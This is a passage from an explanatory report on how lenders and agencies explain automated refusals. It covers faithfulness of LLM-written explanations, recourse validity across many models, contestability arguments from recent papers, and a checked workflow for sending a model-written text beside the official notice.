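Cheng and colleagues could test this by replacing the explanation with one that gives different reasons, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the decision changes. Without such a test, the fact that the model writes the explanation first does little to show that the decision depends on it.

The public mortgage records that Cheng and colleagues used leave out detailed credit histories, which lenders often base refusals on. LEXMA can learn to predict such a refusal from other information, but it can't identify the missed payments that caused it. Its explanation might therefore describe its own prediction accurately but be wrong about why the lender refused the loan.

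#### One decision for two audiences

Cheng and colleagues wanted loan officers and consumers to get different wording for the same decision. They kept the parameters for correct decisions fixed while training the tone, and they report that accuracy hardly changed. On consumer prompts, it fell from 84.0 to 82.5 percent.

But their detailed error figures imply that the decisions did change. On consumer prompts, the model approved about 74 percent of applications before the tone training and about 87 percent afterwards. The new version made fewer wrong refusals but many more wrong approvals, so its overall accuracy barely changed. The version for loan officers still approved about 74 percent, so the two versions must disagree on at least 13 of every 100 applications.

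An officer could therefore read why the system recommends a refusal while the message drafted for the same applicant explains an approval. A lender could avoid this by settling the decision first and having both explanations generated for that decision. But the explanations would then come after the decision, and LEXMA would lose the feature that was supposed to make them faithful.

### What stronger models have improved

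Language models have improved most at rewording an attribution. A model that gets 99 percent of directions right rarely misleads readers, whereas one that gets 71 percent right misleads most of them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* did not include the newest models, which may do even better.

This progress raises a privacy concern, because the models that wrote most accurately in that study were commercial, and a lender using them would have to send applicants' data to another company. Small models that a lender can run on its own computers made more mistakes. That trade-off may be easing, since Gemma-4-31B can run on a lender's own hardware and performed nearly as well as the leading commercial models in Arunkumar V's tests when it was given the rules.

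Models have been less useful for catching one another's mistakes. Arunkumar V gave three of them, including GPT-6 Luna, the rules and the case, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the reasons in an explanation were true. They gave a 4 or 5 to between 84 and 89 percent of explanations, and their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the ones that named a rule behind the refusal.

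## Whether a true explanation helps a person change or contest the decision

An explanation can be faithful in every detail and still be of little use to someone who wants to change or contest the decision. Suppose the lender correctly tells the example applicant that, compared with full marks, card use lowered the score by 50 points and payment record lowered it by 40. That is a good answer for an applicant who only wants to understand the refusal. But an applicant who hopes to get the loan next year also needs to know which change would be enough, and one who suspects a mistake needs evidence of it. The explanation doesn't provide that evidence. It describes the calculation the lender made, so it would be just as faithful if the supplier had recorded a stranger's card balance.

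Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish changing an outcome from contesting it. People who seek recourse accept the decision as sound and want a different one in future, while people who contest a decision think it may be wrong and want the organisation to revoke it. A lender can gain from a better application next year, but it may not want anyone to find its errors.

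### Getting a different result next time

The short notice lists card use and payment record, so the applicant could reasonably start with either.

| Improvement | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income to its maximum | 265 | Refused |
| Payment record to its maximum | 285 | Refused |
| Card use from 40 to 80 | 285 | Refused |
| Card use to its maximum of 90 | 295 | Passes |
| Card use to 60 and payment record to 100 | 295 | Passes |
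| Payment record and income to their maximums | 305 | Passes |

An applicant who chose to improve their payment record might pay every bill on time for years and still be refused again. Improving card use alone would change the decision, but only if the applicant got the maximum score for it. Both factors are true reasons for the refusal, but the notice doesn't show this difference between them.

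Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised counterfactual explanations as an answer to this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A program searches for the application most like the real one that the lender would have approved:

> Choose x′ to make d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that the lender would approve x′.

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* is an altered version, and *d* measures how different they are. The program only needs to test altered applications, so it works even on a model that nobody can interpret. The resulting explanation fits in one sentence and resembles the CJEU's suggestion about varying the person's data.

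The difficulty is in *d*. If it is measured in points, every change that just reaches 295 is the same size, because the applicant always needs 50 more. For example, gaining 50 points for card use counts the same as gaining 40 for payment record and 10 for income. A lender that prefers to change as few factors as possible would recommend improving card use. That may be poor advice for someone who can't pay down the cards but could ask for a smaller loan and wait for old late payments to drop off the record.

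In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan set out what such advice takes for granted. Their four assumptions apply to the lists of reasons that US lenders send as well as to counterfactuals:

- A change in the data corresponds to something the person can do. "Full marks for card use" could mean paying off a balance or getting a higher limit, and the applicant has to work out which.
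- The lender can compare changes in different factors by looking only at its own data. Statistics about past borrowers don't show whether this applicant would find it easier to repay $2,000 or to wait two years.
- The factors matter only to this decision. Someone who empties their savings to clear a card might get the loan and then be unable to pay the rent.
- The model stays the same, improvements never count against the person, and the only outcomes are yes and no. If the lender raises its cutoff to 305 in the meantime, the applicant who reached 295 by following its advice still fails.

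Changing one factor can also affect others. An applicant who pays off a card and then closes it loses that card's limit, so any balances on other cards take up a larger share of the remaining credit limit. Huang and Grote describe proposals to recommend actions instead of changes to the data, using a model of how one factor affects another. A lender would then need to know a lot about cause and effect in people's finances, which its scoring data alone may not show.

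Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also noticed a paradox. Such advice is supposed to respect people's freedom to run their own lives, but a lender must either find out more about those lives to pick the most suitable change, or choose for people without knowing what suits them.

Counterfactuals may not help people more than an ordinary list of reasons. Arunkumar V cites user studies from 2025 in which people who were refused for a single reason obtained recourse equally often with either kind of explanation. A list works less well when a person was refused for several reasons.

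### When fixing a true reason is not enough

In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applying for US public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Given the rules and the application, the model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation. A family that relied on this explanation could spend down its assets, reapply, and be refused again because of the home.

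Arunkumar V calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person is asking for. A student who wants a particular grant, for instance, gets no recourse from a suggestion to apply for a different one. In symbols:

> RV(e) = 1 if the rules approve some case y that differs from the real case x only in the facts Δ.

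*e* is the explanation, and Δ is the set of facts it cites, leaving out what the person asked for.

Whether citing a single reason can pass this test depends on the rules. A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed from it. An explanation gives recourse if and only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing family has two reasons, its assets and its home, which share no facts, so an explanation that cites only one of them can't give recourse.

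The example loan works differently. Assume the length of credit history stays at 55 points, since the applicant can only wait for it to grow. Card use and payment record together guarantee refusal, because even a perfect income score leaves the total at 265. So do card use and income, because a perfect payment record leaves the total at 285. Card use is part of both combinations, so an explanation that cites only card use gives recourse, while one that cites only payment record does not.

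#### How the models did

Arunkumar V turned the seven sets of rules into programs that could compute every reason exactly, and invented 420 refusals, half with a single reason and half with several. The 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts, answering each prompt five times. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse for 95 percent of them.

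When a refusal had several reasons, small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) gave recourse in 23 to 70 percent of their explanations. Models of 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44 to 97 percent, and the five commercial models in 92 to 99 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best. Four open models gave recourse in 89 to 99 percent of their explanations when they reasoned at length before answering, compared with 40 to 77 percent when they did not.

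These averages hide how quickly the results worsened as reasons accumulated:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Same models, told to name every rule | Open models with long reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so the last row is less certain than the others. People in that row had to change between four and five facts on average. The CFPB commentary suggests that US credit notices stop at four reasons, which can create a related problem. Someone with five separate bars to a loan could fix everything on the notice and still be refused.

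Checking whether an explanation's reasons were true did not help predict whether it would give recourse. When one explanation gave recourse and another did not, checking correctness identified the one that did about half the time, no better than chance.

In six of the seven rule sets in Arunkumar V's invented cases, fixing any one reason alone would not have reversed at least 95 percent of the refusals that had several reasons. For public housing, 2,204 of the 2,292 possible refusals had several reasons. These figures don't show how common this failure is among real applicants, because they count every possible combination of facts once. A case with a lifetime sex-offender registration counts as much as a case without one, and most real applicants probably have fewer problems.

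In 86 percent of the housing refusals with several reasons, nothing the applicant could change would have helped, because facts such as immigration status decided the outcome. The same weighting affects this figure, so the real share is probably lower. Some applicants are certainly in this position, though, and the most useful thing to tell them is that there is no point in reapplying under the current rules. The study did not measure whether models tell applicants this.

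#### Which judges noticed, and what helped

The three language models that rated whether the reasons were true were also poor at noticing this failure. They rated the explanation that gave recourse above one that didn't in only 56 to 62 percent of cases. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would lead to approval, GPT-6 Luna scored 97 percent, Gemma-4-31B 92 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67 percent. A housing agency could therefore use a strong model to screen its explanations, but it would have to ask the model about the outcome and first test it against the actual rules.

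When Arunkumar V told three small models to explain exactly what the person would need to change, their results hardly moved. Telling models to name every rule behind the refusal helped much more, raising scores by 14 to 61 percentage points among the 14 open models with the most room to improve, though most of the small ones then also cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Telling models to write for the applicant instead of an audit log also helped most small models, mainly because Arunkumar V lifted the length limit at the same time. The three small models did best, averaging 95 percent, when the reasons were computed with the rules and all included in the prompt.

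Recourse validity is also a generous test, because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar V also tested the specific changes that the explanations proposed. For the three small models asked what to change, the advice worked as written in only 17 to 21 percent of explanations. Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote to the applicant directly, and their advice worked in 8 to 56 percent. "Reduce your card balances" has the same weakness. It names the right factor, but an applicant who follows it and raises card use to 80 points still fails.

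### Showing that the decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal usually needs different counterfactuals from one who wants advice. Advice has to concern things the applicant can change, whereas a discrimination complaint depends on things people mostly can't change, such as age or ethnic origin. "You would have had an interview if you were white" is useless as advice but could be the basis of a strong complaint. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes, and they warn that a decision-maker can choose to send only harmless ones.

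Even an honest employer would have to test many combinations of protected characteristics, because changing only a candidate's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both leads to an interview. Two characteristics give three combinations to test, and five give 31, even if each has only one alternative value. These tests would also miss a system that never receives the candidate's race but relies on a postcode closely correlated with race.

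Three works from 2026 cast doubt on whether explanations help people contest decisions at all.

#### A literature that does not connect

According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic research meant to connect law and explainable AI and found that it mostly fails to do so. If they are right, a lender can't defend an explanation by saying it used a well-known method, because researchers mostly haven't shown that such methods produce what the law requires.

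But adequate explanations may still be possible despite this failing in the research. The example lender could satisfy the CJEU's test by giving the applicant its points table and the applicant's own points, without using any of this research.

The most useful reply is to connect legal requirements to explanation methods, as the three reviewers had already begun to do. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from areas of European law that the debate about the AI Act had neglected. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) then addressed the Act itself. A legal expert on the team grouped the Act's duties by criteria such as who receives the explanation and what it must cover, and the team ranked explanation methods by whether they have the properties those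 duties require.

This is progress, but the ranking covers only how a method extracts information from a model, not how an organisation presents that information to the person. Even with the top-ranked method, an applicant could receive a page of decimals.

#### "Regulatory fiction"

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes the page of decimals the centre of a broader argument:

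1. Explanation methods grew out of the needs of developers, who use them to find faults in their models.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on to protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw output of these methods nor a statement that the lender used AI gives them that knowledge.

A lender that sends only technical explanations creates a "regulatory fiction", because it formally complies with the transparency rules without helping anyone. Górski concludes that the right to an explanation must include a justification, which sets out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the result. Nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert witness also can't just write that the expert decided, and a bank that relies on a credit agency shouldn't do the equivalent.

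The example applicant could do more with a justification than with a list of lost points. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use information that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate to the loan. If the lender had to explain why card use meets this standard, the applicant could reply, for example, that the balance was a single hospital bill that an insurer has since repaid.

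Premise 3 is true of raw output, but that is not enough to support Górski's argument. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers who struggled with passages in which software had highlighted the influential parts. Technical methods can also produce explanations that most people can understand, such as "Full marks for card use would have got you the loan". The CJEU has already ruled that handing over a bare formula is not enough.

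The comparison with judges has a more serious weakness. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons are bad, but a scoring system's decision doesn't depend on the reasons someone writes for it afterwards. A language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, but admits that they may invent facts and proposes supporting them with logical rules written by experts. Even a justification with no invented facts could give reasons that didn't cause the refusal.

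Górski's own proposal avoids the worst of this problem because the right would cover both the technical explanation and the justification, so the applicant could compare them. If the lender cited the applicant's income to justify the refusal, but the attribution showed that card use lowered the score most, the applicant would have good grounds for a complaint.

#### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a perfectly clear explanation usually can't show that a decision was wrong. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards. A refusal is wrong in the fullest sense if the person would have repaid. It is wrong in a weaker sense if the person's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, is high enough for approval. The actual decision can be wrong in both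 senses because the lender relies on an estimate of that chance and on whatever data it has on file.

Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors all show how a model responds when the applicant's data changes. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same for similar data. People then compare these responses with their expectations, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision and that a higher income shouldn't hurt an application.

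Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if those expectations are correct and the model violates one, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. For example, a lender might refuse one person with 294 points and approve an almost identical person with 295. If they deserve the same treatment, the lender has made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval. LIME might also show that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved someone's chances, which looks like a fault in the model. But fixing it might lower the person's estimated risk of default only from 14 to 13 percent, which makes no difference if the lender refuses everyone above 10 percent. Nearly every model has errors somewhere, so finding one near the applicant gives the lender little reason to reverse its decision.

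Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that *would* give the lender a reason, by its own standards, to change the decision. Wrong data is the clearest case, if correcting it changes the result. If the example applicant's true score for card use is 90, the total becomes 295, which is enough to overturn the refusal. If the true score is 70, the lender has still made a mistake, but the total is only 275 and the applicant is still refused.

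Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. A lender usually could have trained many models that fit its data equally well and differed only in minor or arbitrary choices. Suppose 60 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve. At least 40 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 40 percent chance of deciding this case wrongly. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, assuming that the data are right and the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

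This is a strong argument for reviewing the case, but a weaker one for reversing the refusal, which most of the models support. People close to the cutoff will often be in this position, and a lender that approved all of them would have moved its cutoff.

The person may also have relevant evidence that the system never used. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They also prove that ideal models make no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it. But a real lender has no model for a loan applicant's ten years of rent receipts, so the applicant has to argue that the receipts matter, and someone has to consider the argument.

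#### What an explanation can still do

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, which an explanation is more likely to provide. If LIME shows that a larger loan would have helped, the applicant has a fair reason to ask for a human reviewer, even though the refusal may turn out to be right. How much this lower standard helps depends on what the decision-maker requires before a review. Where people can get a review on request, as under the Consumer Credit Directive, they don't need such evidence.

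Discrimination is a bigger exception. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside and consider only whether the lender correctly judged the person's chances of repaying. A counterfactual showing that this applicant would have got the loan with a different ethnic origin, and nothing else changed, is directly about the disputed decision. The applicant could still object to the discrimination even if the lender's estimate were accurate.

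An explanation can also help people find errors in the data used to make a decision. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because it has her debt and income figures wrong. A counterfactual that stated the ratio she needed could reveal the mistake, because she could work out that her true ratio was already low enough. A counterfactual about the size of her deposit would not reveal it. An added text is therefore more useful to someone with wrong data on file if it includes the recorded value. That person can easily dispute "You were using 85 percent of your card limits", but "your card use was high" could lead them to blame themselves.

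### What data access and human review add

Huang and Grote think Aisha's bank should simply show her the data and ask whether they are correct. This lets her find mistakes in any factor, including those no explanation mentions. People already have much of this access, through the right to a free credit report in the US and the rights to see and correct personal data under the GDPR.

They would also let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, so that the decision-maker no longer picks the counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the same, mainly so that people can check whether a correction would change the result. Unlimited questions would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People who learn how a score works can also game it, and those who are already well off may be best able to.

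Most people wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder and good reports from earlier jobs, but might not have realised that either had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers who know the system and the law ask the questions, much as a doctor asks a patient about things the patient wouldn't think to mention. They acknowledge that this would be expensive.

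Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to "what if" access and to information about disagreement between models. This goes further than the CJEU, which did not require organisations to supply the means to test an explanation. Under their proposal, lenders would have to train and check many extra models, and might reveal commercial secrets. The right to submit new evidence has a stronger legal basis, because Article 22(3) explicitly lets people express their point of view.

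Human review matters most for that new evidence, since a scoring system has no input for it. But review can fail if the applicant can't see the data. Suppose the supplier still lists a debt that the example applicant paid off in March, before applying. A conscientious reviewer sees 40 points for card use, adds up the total and confirms the refusal. If the applicant can see the file too, they can send the card company's letter showing a zero balance. The reviewer can then correct the entry, award 90 points and approve the loan.

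## How to share a model-written explanation beside the official notice

The example lender can add a helpful text and still keep it out of its legal reasons if it works in this order:

1. Store the decision and everything that produced it.
2. Write the official notice from that record.
3. Give the language model a short list of approved facts.
4. Check the finished text against those facts and the notice.
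5. Test any advice by rerunning the decision.
6. Send a fixed text instead if a check fails.
7. Keep the text and the details of how the model wrote it.

No regulator prescribes this sequence. Each step guards against a known kind of failure, but the evidence covers individual steps, not all seven together.

### The record and the notice

The record needs to include the applicant's data, the points for each factor, the cutoff and the version of the scoring rule. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warns that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, the prompt, the configuration or the thresholds. A lender that changes its cutoff in June might then be unable to show which cutoff it applied in May. The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ICO,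 2026), recommends an audit trail of the key points in each decision.

The lender writes the notice from this record before any language model runs. That supports two of the conditions for keeping the added text unofficial: the decision came first, and the notice is enough by itself. The lender should send the notice as soon as it is ready. If the software that writes the added text fails, that text can follow later, and the lender still meets its 30-day deadline.

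### What the language model receives

For the example applicant, the approved list could be this short:

- **Card use:** 85 percent of limits; lowered the score; 40 of 90 points.
- **Payment record:** two late payments; lowered the score; 70 of 110 points.
- **Result:** 245 points; 295 needed.
- **Tested change:** card use of 10 percent or less earns 90 points, and the applicant passes at 295.
- **Tested change:** a perfect payment record alone brings the total to 285, and the applicant fails.

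The list leaves out the applicant's name, age and sex. It also leaves out income, because income isn't among the reasons in the notice. (If the applicant made a GDPR access request, the lender would have to include income in its official answer.)

Earlier systems have used similar limits, according to Pratama and Tseng. Their designers gave the model only a few leading factors, told it not to invent numbers, and set it to always choose the most likely next word. But instructing a model does not verify its output, and the model that Pratama and Tseng audited did not follow its instructions.

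The lender should work out the advice itself. In tests by Arunkumar V, the small models whose own advice seldom worked did better when the prompt already gave the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. Even then, their advice worked in only 30 to 69 percent of cases, which leaves too many failures to send the text unchecked.

The model can also make its text easier to check. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes models that return labelled fields, such as a reason code and a citation, for another program to verify. The lender could require the model to tag each sentence with a code for the approved fact behind it, then remove the codes before sending the explanation.

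### The two documents

The official notice might read:

> **Notice of decision, 12 May**
>
> We have refused your loan application.
>
> The principal reasons are the proportion of your card limits in use and your payment record.
>
> An automated system made this decision. You can ask a member of staff to review it.
>
> We used a report from a credit reporting agency. The agency did not make the decision and cannot give you our reasons. You can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes in it.

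A real US notice would also need contact details, the credit score with its key factors, and a statement about discrimination law. The added text could then be:

> **Help with understanding our decision.** A computer program wrote this summary. Our official reasons are in the notice dated 12 May. If the two differ, the notice applies. You scored 245 points and needed 295. Our records show that you were using 85 percent of your card limits, which earned you 40 of 90 points. They also show two late payments, which left you with 70 of 110 points for your payment record. You would have passed if you had been using 10 percent or less of your card limits and nothing else had changed. A perfect payment record alone would not have been enough. Our rules may change, so we cannot promise that a new application will succeed. If any of these figures is wrong, you can tell us, and we will check it and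 look at the decision again.

The text gives points and maximums, which need no baseline, and the recorded values, which the applicant can check.

### Checking the text

Suppose the model had written this instead:

> You were using 58 percent of your card limits, and this was the only reason for our decision. Your payment record counted in your favour, but your recent change of job counted against you. If you bring your card use down to 30 percent, we will approve your next application.

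It reads well, and almost everything in it is wrong:

| Fault | Check that catches it | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| "58 percent" | Numbers | The record has 85 percent |
| "the only reason" | Comparison with the notice | The notice lists two reasons |
| Payment record "in your favour" | Directions | It lowered the score |
| "recent change of job" | Factors | The lender does not score this |
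| "down to 30 percent" | Rerunning the decision | Card use earns 75 points, and the total of 280 still fails |
| "we will approve" | List of banned promises | No approved fact supports a promise |

The last two need separate checks. "Bring your card use down to 10 percent and we will approve you" would pass the rerun, but the lender would be promising an approval that a new cutoff or a new debt could prevent.

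A simple program can compare the numbers. Factors and directions are harder to compare because the wording varies, so lenders would probably use another language model to extract the claims. That model also makes mistakes. A lender can measure how often by planting errors in the numbers, factors and directions of sample texts and counting how many the check misses.

An explanation that scores perfectly for accuracy may still not be ready to send. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* includes a refusal that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from old German credit data. The refusal gave the applicant's estimated risk as 70 percent, against a limit of 25 percent, and listed the length of the loan as the strongest factor. It also correctly explained that a "critical" credit history had helped. All its values, directions and rankings were right. But a reader would naturally conclude that a shorter loan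 might succeed, which nobody had tested. The text also opened with "Your loan application was denied because", which sounds like an official statement of reasons.

None of these checks can catch a wrong figure in the record itself.

When a text fails the checks, the lender can let the model try once more and, if that also fails, use fixed sentences with blanks for the approved figures. The lender should keep the final text, the approved facts, the prompt, the model version and the results of the checks. If someone later finds a fault, the lender can trace everyone who received a text from the same model version.

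### Live chat

In a chat, the lender can't prepare every answer in advance, but it can hold each reply briefly while the checks run. It should also check each reply against the earlier ones. An applicant who is told "mainly your cards" and then "mainly your late payments" has received two conflicting explanations, even if each would pass the checks on its own.

If the applicant asks "What if I paid off half my balance?", the chatbot should run the changed figure through the scoring system and report the result, not estimate it. The chatbot also has to recognise formal requests. "That's not right, my card was paid off" may be a challenge to the decision, and the ICO draft gives UK organisations a month to act on a challenge, with up to two more months for complex cases. It is safest for the chatbot to pass every such message to staff and give the applicant a reference number.

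### A supplier that withholds the details

Suppose the supplier sends only "165" and "card use". The approved list then can't include the 85 percent, the 40 points or any advice about cards. But the lender can test its own part of the score. Full marks for income would raise the total to only 265, so the text can include a warning that asking for a smaller loan would not have been enough. It can also include the supplier's contact details and a note that the lender doesn't know how the supplier divided its points.

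This is still a poor explanation, and an official notice based on so little information might be inadequate too. The lender should address this when it signs the contract with the supplier. A supplier that refuses to reveal its formula could still agree to return a new score for altered data, so the lender could test advice about card use without learning how the supplier calculates the score.

### Appeals and corrections

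The applicant can use the added text however they like in an appeal, including as evidence against the lender. The lender should not use it to defend the refusal, and a reviewer has to decide from the record and any new evidence. In its draft, the ICO expects reviewers to have both the record and any new evidence, and the authority to change the decision. It also expects the organisation to record how they carried out the review, and adds that frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Random spot checks by staff don't count as human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to ask for it.

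If only the model-written explanation is wrong, the lender sends a corrected one and gives the applicant more time to appeal if the mistake could have discouraged them from appealing. If the notice gives the wrong reasons, the lender has to replace the notice.

If the data are wrong, correcting the explanation alone does not fix the decision. The lender has to correct the data, rerun the decision and issue the result as a new decision. It also has to get the error corrected at the source, or the supplier may send the same wrong balance next time. How the person gets the source corrected depends partly on where the record came from, as PYMNTS reports for rental history.

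A correction can change the reasons for a refusal even when the refusal stands. For example, if the applicant's card use should have earned 70 points, the applicant loses 40 points on payment record and only 20 each on card use and income. The lender therefore has to choose the principal reasons again before the model writes the explanation.

### Current guidance and practice

The ICO's draft could change what counts as "added" in the UK. The ICO interprets the duty to give "information" about a decision as a duty to explain the outcome for the person concerned, and says that repeating the general privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, it suggests the person might need to know which data the system used, over what period, and which risk factors it found. The sample added text comes closer to this than the sample notice does, so a UK lender should put the approved facts in the notice itself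 and use the model only to reword them.

The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, advises organisations to avoid technical descriptions of algorithms and to consider whether their wording may confuse people. It also recommends giving people secure online access to the data, where possible, so that they can check it.

The draft covers tools bought from vendors and will inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Burges Salmon (2026) expected the code by the end of the year, but on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

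US bank supervisors offer less guidance on explanations. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses that phrase for what most people call AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners on 4 November. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Examiners may still consider whether a bank has defined what its system is allowed to do, governs its prompts and outputs as data, and has a fallback. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal involving AI, and independent audits of lending models. US lenders must already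 give applicants specific reasons, so the audits would probably change more than the guaranteed explanations.

Organisations publish little about how they write these texts. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* gives a detailed account, though the US lending company is promoting its own technology. Upstart says that it groups related factors, ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant, and checks whether a phrase such as "balances too high" fits that person. If the applicant left out their savings, the notice cites a lack of information instead of implying that the savings were too small. A language model drafts the message for a group of factors, and a person edits it before the company starts using it. Upstart gives no error rates, and its account covers official notices, not added texts. But the design is sensible, because a person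 can review the wording before any applicant sees it.

Public bodies have also used human checks, and at least one failed. Canada's immigration department told Kémy Adé that an officer had verified the generated content, but its letter described job duties Adé had never claimed. Comparing each duty with the application would have caught the mistake.

### Gaming, trade secrets and access

An applicant who knows the 10 percent threshold could borrow from a friend, clear their card balances for a week and apply. The lender can reduce this kind of gaming by averaging balances over several months. The lender wants applicants to pay off their cards for good, so doing that isn't gaming. Arunkumar V similarly distinguishes between systems, arguing that full reasons can help an attacker probe a computer system's access rules, but that a benefits agency should give applicants every reason, or at least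 tell them that more than one applies.

A competitor could collect enough of these texts to rebuild the example lender's points table. If the table is commercially valuable, the lender could give ranges instead of exact points, but this would make the result harder for the applicant to check.

Language models can help people who need simpler words or another language, but a translation can reverse the direction of a factor's effect or turn "could" into "will". The lender should run the checks again on the translated text. It should also translate the notice, because a label telling people to rely on the notice is useless if they can't read it. Processing some data with an outside model may also be illegal. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* gives the example of Vietnam, whose data-localisation rules restrict sending customers' text to models hosted abroad.

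### Choosing between the alternatives

| Option | What the person gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | The required reasons | Often too little to act on |
| Fixed templates | Correct facts and tested advice, without delay | No answers to unexpected questions |
| Human explainer | Someone who can listen to new evidence | Cost, waiting time and differences between staff |
| Directly readable scoring model | A rule they can check themselves | Possibly less accurate predictions, and easier gaming |
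| Language model with checks | Answers and wording that suit them | Mistakes that get past the checks |

For the example lender, templates are the best choice. The table has only four factors, so the lender needs a sentence or two for each, with blanks for the figures and the tested changes. One person could review them all in an afternoon. A template could have produced the sample added text, and using a language model would only have added ways to get it wrong.

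A language model is easier to justify when applicants ask follow-up questions or speak many languages, or when the system uses hundreds of inputs. Even then, the lender can have the model draft reusable sentences in advance, as Upstart says it does, and generate live answers only when those sentences don't answer the question.

A person is better than a model when the applicant thinks the decision is wrong, because staff with the right authority can review a bank letter and act on it. Staff can also misstate a score, so they need the same approved facts as the model.

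A readable scoring model makes every other option easier, but most people will still want some help with a points table. Sending the notice alone is the right choice when the lender can't get the breakdown of a score or test its advice, provided the notice meets the law by itself. The applicant learns less but avoids spending a year acting on a guess.
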